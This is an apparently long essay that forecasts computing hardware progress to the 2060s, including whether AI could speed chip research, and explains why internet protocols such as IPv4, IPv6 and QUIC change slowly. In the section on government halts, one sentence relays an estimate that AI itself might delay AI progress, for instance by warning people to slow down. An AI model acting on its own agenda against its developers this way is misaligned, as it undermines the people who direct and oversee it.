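The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI will soon do all the work of researchers, at least in AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

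Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple extrapolations of several trends then put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

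These forecasts change a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed, and even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A model that was so wrong within three months can't be trusted to get the year right. But it underestimated progress, and for the 2060s the year makes little difference. If AI of this kind arrived ten years late, in 2037, it would still have more than two decades to work on chips.

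A more serious limitation is that the 2027 milestone covers research on AI software. Only the broader milestone, which covers virtually all tasks, would clearly include the work of chip engineers.

### Waiting for wafers

Even brilliant chip researchers have to wait for the factory. A group working on 2D transistors, for example, has to make a wafer to run its tests. Frostbite's agents ran all their tests in simulation, so when many of the numbers in their 141-page first specification turned out to be physically impossible, the team could delete it and start again at once.

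The effect of such waits follows from a simple formula. If thinking and simulation take up a share f of development time, and AI does that part s times faster, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The table assumes that AI does the thinking 100 times faster from 2026 onwards, and that density would otherwise double every ten years.

| Share spent on thinking and simulation | Overall speed-up | Density doubles every | Gain by 2060 |
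|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years | 11-fold |
| 20% | 1.25 | 8 years | 19-fold |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years | about 105-fold |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.1 years | about 80,000-fold |

Nobody knows the right share for chip research, and the results depend heavily on it. If the AI thought a million times faster instead of 100 times faster, the first three rows would hardly change.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the number of experiments as fixed. Choosing them as well as Opus 5.5 does on TasteVal would cut the waiting by more than half, and a company can run many wafers side by side. It is too optimistic in another, because TasteVal's problems were easy to check, with an answer typically taking less than ten minutes to score. It isn't clear that a skill AI learned from fast, clean feedback will carry over to materials science, where a result takes months and a failed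 device can have a dozen possible causes. The best human experts repeated experiments to see whether an improvement was luck, but Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. Failing to repeat experiments would do more damage in a laboratory. But companies that own factories have decades of measurements to train AI on, and people learn materials science from slow, messy feedback too.

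Factories are slow to build, and the machines inside them come from a few suppliers who would all have to expand at once. This is a strong objection for a forecast of the 2030s but a much weaker one for the 2060s, because 34 years is long enough to build several generations of factories even at the present pace.

But AI can't change physical limits, however capable it becomes. The last row of the table would leave each logic cell with less area than a single silicon atom occupies, so reaching it would require stacking thousands of layers and finding a way to cool them. AI therefore can't restore Moore's Law for flat chips and sustain it until 2060.

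AI could, however, bring chips to their limits sooner. If efficiency doubled every year, silicon would achieve its estimated remaining 207-fold improvement in under eight years. Unless AI also led to a successor to silicon, hardware would then stop improving well before the 2060s. Fast AI progress could therefore make Cegłowski's plateau more likely, though at a much higher level than he had in mind.

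### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the most detailed case that AI wouldn't rapidly accelerate hardware. Sanders had studied possible replacements for the silicon transistor for his PhD and was working at OpenAI. The two asked whether AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043, and estimated that this would require costs to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected hardware to supply only a 10- to 100-fold improvement in computing per dollar.

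They started from Nvidia's A100 and H100, between which computing per dollar improved 2.1-fold in about three years. That is 27% a year, or about 38-fold over fifteen years if it continued. They gave a 50% chance of roughly a tenfold gain, 40% of roughly 100-fold, and 8% of 1,000-fold or more. They had already included AI design tools and enormous investment in the higher figures, because they were assuming a world on its way to transformative AI.

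Their main reason for doubting that AI would help more was the energy a transistor uses. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts on its gate to change the current tenfold. A switch that passes 100,000 times as much current when on as when off therefore needs about 0.3 volts, whatever its material or shape. Avoiding this limit requires a different kind of switch or extreme cold. They also pointed to the long wait between prototype and mass production. They wrote that AI researchers would face "the same exact difficulties as us humans".

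Computing per dollar has since grown faster than they expected, at 49% a year according to Epoch AI, compared with their 27%. Most of that came from chip design and lower markups. This doesn't refute them, because they had said they were unsure about design, and AI's contribution so far looks small. Their argument gets weaker over time, though, because much of it is about delay, and they were "very open-minded to longer timescales" for replacing silicon. The voltage limit will still exist in 2060, but a different kind of switch might be available by then.

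### Forecasts that leave AI out

Many hardware forecasts assume there will be no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters state this assumption, and anyone who simply extends a past trend makes it implicitly, because human researchers produced the trend.

There are decent reasons to leave the effects of advanced AI out of a hardware forecast. People often want such a forecast in order to predict when advanced AI will arrive, so including its effects would be circular. It is also very hard to say anything useful about hardware progress after that point, whereas past trends offer at least some guide to progress without advanced AI.

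But the result covers only part of the future:

Chance of a plateau = P(no such AI) × P(plateau without it) + P(such AI) × P(plateau with it)

Suppose there is a 25% chance of no transformative AI before 2060, and an 80% chance of a plateau in that case. That scenario adds 20 percentage points to the overall chance of a plateau, which could be anywhere from 20% to 95% depending on what happens to chips if transformative AI does arrive. A careful study of chip trends might improve the 80% estimate, but it can't reveal much about the other 75% of cases.

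If there is still no transformative AI by 2060, something will probably have held it back. AI may have needed more computing than anyone could afford, governments may have stopped it, or a war may have destroyed the chip factories. Most of these would also be bad for hardware, so a forecast that assumes no transformative AI should probably be lower than past trends suggest.

### If governments call a halt

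Lifland and colleagues call for such a halt, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what people intend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that, in a world heading for transformative AI, there was a 30% chance that regulation would derail it before 2043, a 10% chance that AI itself would cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down, and a 30% chance that war would derail it, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the main example. That leaves a 44% chance of avoiding all three (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7).

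A ban on training more capable AI would still allow chip research, but it would prevent the development of AI researchers that could speed it up. It would also remove some of the industry's funding, because data centres buy some of their chips in the expectation of better models. Existing models would still need chips to run on, so the industry wouldn't go back to where it was in 2014.

Limits on chips themselves would have a more direct effect. They would also be easier to enforce than most technology bans, because every leading chipmaker depends on ASML's machines. A limit on the number of chips alone wouldn't achieve much for long, since one chip that is twice as fast can replace two. Governments would have to limit performance as well, which would make chip performance plateau by law.

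A limit on AI chips would have to last for decades to matter in the 2060s. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted 52 years, but few people lost much because of it. A limit on AI chips would cost some countries and companies large sums every year, and any of them could gain by cheating. A war over Taiwan would suddenly cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips, but engineers elsewhere would still know how to make them, so this would more likely set hardware back by years than by decades.

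## Forecasts to the 2060s and how far to trust them

Most long-range forecasts of computing hardware extend a past trend, fit an S-curve, reason from physical limits, or assume that a new technology will replace the current one when its progress slows. These methods produce very different forecasts for the 2060s because small differences in yearly growth compound over forty years. Some of the forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

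### Extending a trend

Extending a trend assumes that the causes of past growth will stay as strong as they were. The forecaster also has to choose how much of the past to use. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that computing per dollar had improved tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but only tenfold every eight years over the previous 75. GPUs, by then the cheapest source of computing, were taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold. Over the 39 years from 2026 to 2065, the 25-year trend would bring a 5.6-billion-fold gain, the 75-year trend a 75,000-fold gain and the slowest GPU rate a 270-fold gain.

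All of these were reasonable readings of the data in 2017. AI chips have since improved by 49% a year, or tenfold in just under six years. That is faster than a forecast based on the GPU trend, but slower than one based on the 25-year trend.

The data are also less reliable than the neat trend lines suggest. AI Impacts caught many of its own mistakes because the results looked implausible, so it warned that the remaining errors are probably biased towards results it found plausible.

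### S-curves and ceilings

An S-curve starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. In the usual version, the logistic curve, growth slows as the ceiling gets closer:

Growth rate now = early growth rate × (1 − present level ÷ ceiling)

At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is only 1% below a pure exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. Data on computing prices are easily off by 10%, so you can't see a ceiling in them until it is close. For a quantity that doubles every 2.5 years, a 10% gap appears only about eight years before the old trend would have hit the ceiling.

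A temporary slowdown can also look like the top of an S-curve. Someone who fitted one to Nordhaus's data in 1979, after two slow decades, might well have forecast a plateau just before growth sped up.

Reasoning from ceilings avoids this problem by taking the ceiling from physics. It can show how much improvement is still possible, but not whether or how fast engineers will achieve it. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster far below any physical limit. The method also fails if engineers get around one of the conditions behind the ceiling, as they did when they printed chip features smaller than simple optics seemed to allow.

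### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that the limits of any one technology hardly matter. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he charted computing per dollar since 1900 through five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and as its progress slowed, another technology took over. The combined curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time gets shorter.

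*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post, extends the chart with a $270 AMD graphics card. It puts the doubling time at 0.93 years and falling, and projects a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under a plain exponential. Its author fitted the curve by eye, but thought the gain would be at least 100-fold.

Three of those seven years have passed. Computing per dollar should have risen ninefold in that time, even if the doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years. AI chips improved by 49% a year, or about 3.3-fold, which is much closer to the 2.7-fold rise expected from the plain exponential. The comparison is rough because the chart used a consumer card, but consumer hardware has hardly done better.

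A former chip designer who replied to the post pointed out that the last three 100-fold gains in computing per dollar took 6, 9 and 11 years, so progress has slowed rather than accelerated. The post also claims that exponential forecasts would have been too low at any point in the past century. This was true for much of the 20th century, but a forecast that extended the fast trend of the 1990s would have been far too high.

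Kurzweil's pattern rests on only four changes of technology, all between about 1940 and 1970, and his chart leaves out the technologies that failed. Transistors were already on sale when vacuum tubes reached their limits, but no successor to silicon processors is in mass production now. Kurzweil expected ordinary chips to reach their limits by about 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Improvement in chips did slow around then, but three-dimensional circuits have so far replaced ordinary ones only in memory.

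His AI forecast may prove more accurate. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But it could arrive then even if hardware progress does not accelerate.

### Cotra's six orders of magnitude

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast hardware progress in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her forecast as computing per dollar doubling every 2.5 years and levelling off by 2100, after improving by about six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous sixty years. Doubling every 2.5 years, it would take 50 years to make that millionfold gain, so progress would level off around 2070.

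For roughly the first twenty years, she multiplied specific improvements:

3 (transistors) × 6 (chips designed for AI) × 2 (research costs) × 2 (purchase costs) × 2 (scale and optimisation) = 144

The factors for research and purchase costs come from the slowdown. If chips improve more slowly, manufacturers can spread their research spending over more years, and buyers can keep each chip longer. A 144-fold gain in twenty years means doubling every 2.8 years, so these factors roughly support her pace.

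They don't account for a further gain of nearly 7,000-fold. Cotra attributed it to improvements nobody had thought of yet and to new kinds of hardware, with optical computing as her best example. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her view that after about 2040 the forecast was "substantially more murky and likely incorrect". Her ceiling is therefore mostly a judgement about successors to silicon, and it shouldn't count as independent evidence that those successors will work.

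In 2022 Cotra raised her forecast for 2025 about tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, because the original had used an outdated chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that AI programs would use a third of a chip's theoretical speed when they had reached about half. At the rate of progress she forecast, a tenfold error equals about eight years. That is a serious mistake in a five-year forecast, but over 45 years it mainly changes when growth reaches the ceiling.

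Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, did no better. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, 31 or 32 of them answered questions about hardware costs. Their median forecasts imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years until 2050, so that computing per dollar grows about 18% a year. Hadshar reports that by 2023 computing was cheaper than the range they had given for 2024. Some had worked from an outdated Wikipedia table, and according to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data.

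### Epoch AI's end of GPU progress

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, forecast a much earlier stop. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the growth in speed. It then extended both trends to their limits. Transistors could shrink to between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by giving each one fewer transistors, but only down to roughly the lowest number per core in existing designs.

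The median dates for these two limits were 2030 and 2033. GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, unless a new kind of technology took over.

The earliest of those dates is weeks away, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. But GPUs have already passed the lower end of its speed range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from early 2025, performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, so GPUs can get at most about ten times faster before exceeding the range.

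A more serious weakness is how the model measures transistors. It uses the length in the process node's name, because this had historically shrunk in step with the smallest part of the transistor. But imec's A7 node, which corresponds to 0.7 nanometres, has a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and imec plans two more nodes by 2038. In the model, progress therefore ends when the length in the node's name reaches the size of an atom, though the transistor is still far larger.

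Epoch AI listed other limitations. The model assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they hit the limit, but the pace has already slowed. It also leaves out stacked chips and the circuits that GPUs devote to AI. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, but nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations on those circuits, so AI computing could keep getting faster even if progress on the model's measure stopped.

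### An estimate to 2045

An estimate posted on the forum LessWrong around the end of 2025 has computing per dollar growing about 1.4-fold a year until 2045. It assumes that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work, before then. The calculation has two parts:

Operations per second per dollar = 1.25-fold a year (computing per area) × 1.1-fold a year (area per dollar) ≈ 1.4-fold a year

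Computing per area had been growing 1.35-fold a year, mostly through density, and the estimate allows for a slowdown. It also assumes that area per dollar will rise because Nvidia's markup will gradually disappear, which gives a one-time fourfold gain, and because manufacturing will get about 5% cheaper each year. Together, these gains would make computing roughly 840 times cheaper in twenty years.

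One year is too short to test this forecast, but its inputs look optimistic. It assumes that density grows by 10% to 20% a year, plus occasional jumps from new technologies. TSMC's plans to 2029 imply about 7% a year, and imec's roadmap to 2038 implies 9.5%. Silicon has also been getting more expensive per unit of area. If density follows imec's roadmap, better design adds 10% a year, manufacturing costs stay flat and markups fall as the forecast assumes, computing per dollar grows by about 29% a year until 2045. Once the markup has gone, growth drops to about 20%.

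Even the gain from lower markups may be smaller than it looks, because servers are only part of the cost of an AI data centre. If server prices fell fourfold and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall only 1.8-fold.

### Constant growth until 2065

The table shows the total gain by 2065 at several growth rates, and when each rate would reach four ceilings. Epoch AI's ceiling limits speed per chip, Cotra's limits computing per dollar, and the other two limit energy efficiency. Cotra allowed a millionfold gain from 2020. At the pace she assumed, a gain of about 190,000-fold would have remained by 2026.

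| Growth per year | Gain from 2026 to 2065 | Epoch AI's GPU ceiling (10-fold) | Silicon's energy ceiling (130-fold) | Cotra's price ceiling (190,000-fold) | Landauer limit (3-million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7-fold | after 2065 | after 2065 | after 2065 | after 2065 |
| 10% | 41-fold | 2050 | after 2065 | after 2065 | after 2065 |
| 20% | 1,200-fold | 2039 | 2053 | after 2065 | after 2065 |
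| 40% | 500,000-fold | 2033 | 2040 | 2062 | after 2065 |
| 49% | 5.7-million-fold | 2032 | 2038 | 2056 | 2063 |

Growth of 5% or 10% a year could continue until 2065 without a successor to silicon, if Epoch AI's ceiling turns out to be too low. Growth of 40% couldn't, because energy efficiency would hit silicon's ceiling around 2040. Prices could keep falling for a few years after that, but the cost of electricity would soon stop the decline. The present growth rate of 49% would pass every ceiling in the table, including the Landauer limit.

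At 20% a year, efficiency would need a successor by the early 2050s, but prices could probably keep falling on silicon until the 2060s.

### Technology costs as a random walk

A good forecast should also say how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this from the cost histories of 66 technologies, ranging from milk to DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

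ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + drift + shock

This is a random walk with drift. A bad year doesn't get made up later; it leaves every future cost higher than it would have been. To forecast, you start from the latest cost and extend the average past drift. The typical error is:

Typical error in ln(cost) = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the usual size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the past data. The term τ reflects the new shocks that add up over the forecast period. The term τ²/m reflects error in the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from noisy data, and that error repeats every year. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the error in the drift adds more uncertainty than the new shocks do.

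Farmer and Lafond tested the model by using six years of past data to forecast later years, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about 1.4 times as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to good and bad years tending to come in runs, and adjusted the formula to account for it.

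Their data contain 37 yearly changes in transistor prices, with a drift of −0.50 (a fall of 39% a year) and a K of 0.24. With the adjustment, the 95% range extends a factor of 10 either side of the central forecast after ten years, 37 after twenty and about 400 after forty. After forty years, transistors are 485 million times cheaper in the central forecast and more than a million times cheaper even at the bottom of the range. Under the model, the chance that they become less than ten times cheaper is below one in a million. That probability is far too low, since the cost of an advanced transistor may now be rising and the model assumes that the drift of the best decades never changes.

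A more cautious starting point is that computing per dollar has grown by 20% a year for twenty years, with shocks of the usual size for a technology improving at that speed (K of about 0.16). The central forecast for 2065 is then a 1,200-fold gain, with a 95% range from 12-fold to about 125,000-fold, or average growth of 6.6% to 35% a year.

The bottom of even this range is probably too high, because the model includes no limits on improvement. Farmer and Lafond noted that their data include several breaks in trend, so the measured errors reflect these to some extent. But they chose technologies that had improved over the whole record, and a forecaster at the start couldn't have known which ones would. There was also evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

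Their forecast for solar panels has held up reasonably well. The trend implied that the price would fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 27 cents in 2024. The actual 2024 price was around 10 cents, within the forecast's 95% range. This result supports using the formula to forecast eleven years ahead, but not forty.

Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time wouldn't protect against a break in the trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

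### The record of past forecasts

People have been predicting the end of chip progress for more than fifty years. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated that a transistor's channel couldn't get much shorter than 240 nanometres. Manufacturers went below that length in the late 1990s. By 2000, predictions of the end of Moore's Law were so common that they had become an industry joke. Transistor density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades.

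The pessimists were mostly wrong about transistor counts and density, but optimists have also made mistakes about clock speeds and dates. One was the roadmap that predicted 10 GHz processors, and imec has had to push back some of its dates. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre node around 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019.

Very few studies test forecasts made more than thirty years ahead. One of the best uses a list of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright reported a panel's judgment that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright credited the long, steady fall in the cost of these technologies. This result is encouraging for computing forecasts in general, but less so now that the steady fall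 in cost is in doubt.

Experts and simple trends can also miss in opposite directions. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if past growth continued. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. They supplied about 7% in 2024, so the trend forecast was much too high, and the agency's scenario now looks too low. Official and industry forecasts did worse on nuclear power, underestimating American costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

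### What false alarms are worth

The longer a trend lasts, the more false predictions of its end accumulate, so the number of false alarms is little evidence of how long the trend will continue. False alarms give more reason to distrust people who say that engineers have run out of ideas than to distrust a measurement of the distance left to a physical limit, although Hoeneisen and Mead's limit was also calculated from physics and was badly wrong.

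Gates are now about 15 nanometres long, a sixteenth of the limit predicted in 1972. An error that large can't happen again for gate length, because another sixteenfold reduction would make gates less than a nanometre long, or under two repeats of the silicon crystal.

The estimated ceiling on silicon's energy efficiency leaves more room for error. The 1972 limit was wrong by a factor of 16 in length, or about 260 in area. If the efficiency ceiling were also 260 times too low, chips could still become about 33,000 times as efficient as they are today. Efficiency could then grow by 20% a year beyond 2065, but at 40% a year it would reach the ceiling around 2057. The history of false alarms therefore gives good reason to doubt that progress must stop in the 2030s, but little reason to expect the old pace to continue until 2065.

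False alarms deserve more weight when the forecast is about price, because nobody has measured how cheaply a factory could make a chip of a given design, and the electricity needed to run it sets a minimum far below present costs.

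## Why the internet's foundations have changed so little

A hardware forecast settles only half of Cegłowski's prediction. The other half is that the internet of 2060 will look much like the one of 2014. Whether this is right depends on which part of the internet you look at: the cables and radio links that carry signals, the protocols that let different networks and machines exchange data, the services that run on top of them, such as search engines and shops, or what people do with those services.

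The prediction is strongest for the protocols. It is plausible for cables and radio links if it means that the same kinds of equipment will be in use, since most of today's equipment will wear out before 2060. It is weaker for services. It is almost certain to hold for what people do online if the categories are broad enough, since people will presumably still send messages, shop and watch videos.

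### How a web page reaches a reader

When someone opens a web page, roughly this happens:

1. The browser looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back a numerical address.
2. It opens a connection to the server at that address. The usual transport protocol, TCP, numbers the pieces of data so that the receiver can put them in order and request any that went missing.
3. The browser and the server agree on encryption keys, using TLS.
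4. The browser requests the page, using HTTP.
5. The data travels in packets. The Internet Protocol (IP) labels each packet with the addresses of the sender and the receiver.
6. Routers pass the packets from network to network. To know where to send them, they rely on BGP, with which each network announces the addresses it can reach.

| Job | Protocol | First version | Latest major version |
|---|---|---|---|
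| Transport | TCP | 1974 | 1981 |
| Addresses | IP | 1981 (IPv4) | 1998 (IPv6) |
| Names | DNS | 1983 | 1987 |
| Routing | BGP | 1989 | 1994 |
| Web pages | HTTP | 1991 | 2022 (HTTP/3) |
| Encryption | TLS | 1995 (as SSL) | 2018 (TLS 1.3) |

HTTP and TLS have changed most often. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* lists earlier versions of HTTP from 1996, 1999 and 2015. A new version of HTTP mainly affects the browser and the server, rather than every network between them as a new version of IP does.

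### Why shared protocols are hard to replace

The internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, once replaced its basic protocol. Its 8-bit addresses allowed only 256 machines. On 1 January 1983 every machine had to restart with TCP/IP, whose 32-bit addresses allow about 4.3 billion, as Huston recounts in *IPv6* (2026). Nobody could order such a switch now, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks with no central authority.

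Changes also have to work with the equipment between sender and receiver. Firewalls block traffic they don't recognise, and other devices rewrite parts of each packet in ways that work only if the format never changes. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, collected examples for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards. The designers of IPv4 set aside an eighth of all addresses for future use. Engineers later used half of that block for multicast, which sends the same data to many machines at once. The other half, about 268 million addresses, is still unusable, although addresses have been scarce for years. TCP Fast Open, a way to send data sooner, failed on only a few network paths, but those failures were enough to stop its deployment.

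Even a well-designed way of adding features stops working if nobody uses it. TLS had a sensible method for agreeing on a version, but so many servers and devices failed when they received an unfamiliar version number that the designers of TLS 1.3 had to invent another method. Email avoided this problem because people constantly add new header fields, and any mail program that couldn't ignore an unknown one would soon break. Some browsers now deliberately send meaningless values so that equipment that can't handle new values fails early, while it is still easy to fix.

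### Thirty years of moving to IPv6

In 1990 engineers realised that the internet would soon run short of addresses. According to one forecast, an important block of them would run out in 1994. The engineers postponed the problem by giving out addresses more sparingly. They also designed IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses are practically inexhaustible.

IPv6's 128-bit addresses don't fit into IPv4's 32-bit address fields, so a machine that has only IPv6 can't talk directly to one that has only IPv4. A network that adopts IPv6 must keep running IPv4 as well until nearly everyone else has switched. It pays for two systems and gains little, because IPv6 is not noticeably faster or more secure. Early attempts to send IPv6 traffic through IPv4 networks made its reputation worse. According to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific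 region, one method failed in 20% to 30% of attempts and another in about 40%.

The table shows the share of users with working IPv6. Google counts its own users, and its figures come from *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* (York, 2015), *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) and *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). APNIC tests users through online adverts and weights the results by each country's online population. Its latest figure comes from *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026).

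| Date | Google's users | All users, according to APNIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | | 0.5% |
| September 2015 | 8% | |
| Early 2018 | | 17.4% |
| Spring 2021 | 35% | |
| April 2022 | 40% | |
| Late 2024 | | just over a third |
| June 2025 | 49.6% | |
| March–April 2026 | 50.1% | 42% |

IPv6 adoption varies widely by country. Ford gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. IPv6 also carries a smaller share of traffic than the adoption averages suggest. It accounted for 29% of requests to sites that offered both protocols in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. At a large exchange in Seattle, where networks swap traffic, its share was only about 10%, as Bush notes in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026). The Seattle figure probably understates the share that users receive, because much of the video they watch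 over IPv6 comes from copies inside their provider's network and never crosses an exchange.

In 2024 APNIC projected that IPv6 adoption would reach 100% in late 2045 if the trend since 2020 continued in a straight line. Google's measure of adoption rose by 10.1 percentage points between April 2022 and March 2026, or 2.6 a year. At that pace the remaining 49.9 points would take 19 years, which also gives 2045.

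Even 2045 may be too early for the transition to IPv6 to finish. When APNIC made its projection, adoption in the United States had been flat since mid-2019, and the worldwide share measured by Google rose by only half a percentage point in the nine months to March 2026. Progress also tends to slow when only the holdouts remain. Providers could, however, drop IPv4 before everyone has switched, once the few remaining users no longer justify the cost of supporting it. It would not be surprising if parts of the internet still ran IPv4 in 2060, when the protocol will be almost eighty years old.

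### How the internet got by without enough addresses

The address shortage hurt less than people expected because of network address translation (NAT). A home router gives each device a private address that is valid only inside the home. When a device sends a packet, the router replaces that address with its own public one and adds a port number from 0 to 65,535. It keeps a table of these numbers so that it can pass each reply to the right device.

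Mobile providers also use network address translation (NAT) to share IPv4 addresses among many customers. Huston estimates that NAT in effect adds about 20 bits to IPv4 addresses, multiplying the supply by about a million, because devices can take turns using the same port. He puts the number of connected devices at about 40 billion, nearly ten times the number of IPv4 addresses. In 2024 the market price of an address held steady at $30 to $40, which suggests that buyers could find enough addresses.

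Servers share addresses too. A browser sends the name of the site it is requesting while it sets up the encrypted connection, so one machine with one address can host many sites. Most popular content now comes from content delivery networks, which keep copies close to users, and DNS often directs each user to a nearby copy.

IPv4 has survived partly because it now does less than it was designed to do. In the original design, any machine could contact any other directly. Now most devices can only open connections to servers, and names serve many of the purposes that permanent addresses once did. The internet looks much the same to its users, but some engineers regret the change because it makes people depend on a few large companies to connect them.

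### QUIC got past the old equipment

Google began testing QUIC, a replacement for TCP, in 2013. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) explains that even simple changes to TCP were expected to take a decade or more to spread. TCP is usually part of the operating system, so users had to update the operating system to get a new version. An entirely new transport protocol would have been even harder to deploy, since many firewalls and NAT devices would have blocked it.

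QUIC avoids both problems. It travels inside packets of UDP, a simple protocol from 1980 that most equipment already lets through. It also encrypts most of its control information, so devices along the path can't read it or come to depend on its details. And it can run inside an app, so Google could change it by updating the app.

QUIC's main benefit is that connections start faster. With TCP and the version of TLS then in use, a browser needed three round trips to the server before it could request a page. QUIC needs one for a new server and often none for a server the browser has connected to before. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, that saves 200 to 300 milliseconds. Langley and colleagues found that QUIC cut the delay in Google searches by 8% on desktops and 3.6% on phones, and that YouTube videos paused to load 15% to 18% less often.

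By 2017, after four years, QUIC carried an estimated 7% of internet traffic, a share IPv6 had taken about two decades to reach. Google controlled a popular browser, a popular video app and the servers they connected to, so it could deploy QUIC at both ends without asking anyone. Encryption that resists quantum computers has recently spread in much the same way. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), using data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that this encryption protected 57% of requests from users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier. Only 12% of the website servers behind Cloudflare, where millions of separate operators have to act, supported it.

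But QUIC's success has limits. HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that runs on QUIC, carried 20.2% of requests in the same quarter, down from 23.0% a year earlier. HTTP/1, whose current form dates from the 1990s, carried 27.4%. Bots' share of requests rose from 30% to 35% over that year, and many bots use old software. If bots never used HTTP/3, their growth would account for about 60% of the decline in HTTP/3's share.

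QUIC has not replaced the internet's foundations either. It still needs IP addresses, DNS and BGP, and it reached users only because existing networks could carry it as ordinary UDP traffic. New protocols can spread quickly if they run on top of old ones, but that dependence makes the old ones even harder to remove.

### Whether a hardware plateau would keep protocols stable

The internet's core protocols stayed in place while hardware improved faster than it probably ever will again. At the long-run doubling time of about two years, transistor counts rose roughly 430,000-fold between 1983 and 2021. The internet's foundations can therefore stay the same even if hardware keeps improving.

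Cheap hardware helped to preserve IPv4. A NAT device has to look up and rewrite addresses in every packet, and content delivery networks need a lot of storage. Without decades of cheaper chips, both would have cost much more, and the move to IPv6 would have been more urgent.

This suggests that a plateau could make the protocols less stable by giving engineers a reason to remove wasteful workarounds, but traffic would have to grow a lot before the cost of those workarounds became a serious problem again. Computing is already cheap enough for NAT, and it wouldn't become more expensive just because it stopped improving.

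The end of Moore's Law would more likely slow changes to the internet's foundations than speed them up. New equipment has often brought new protocols. APNIC attributes part of the rise of IPv6 after 2012 to 4G mobile networks, which could run both IPv4 and IPv6 without the extra cost of doing so on 3G. If chips stopped improving, companies would have less reason to replace equipment, and devices that block unfamiliar traffic would stay in use longer.

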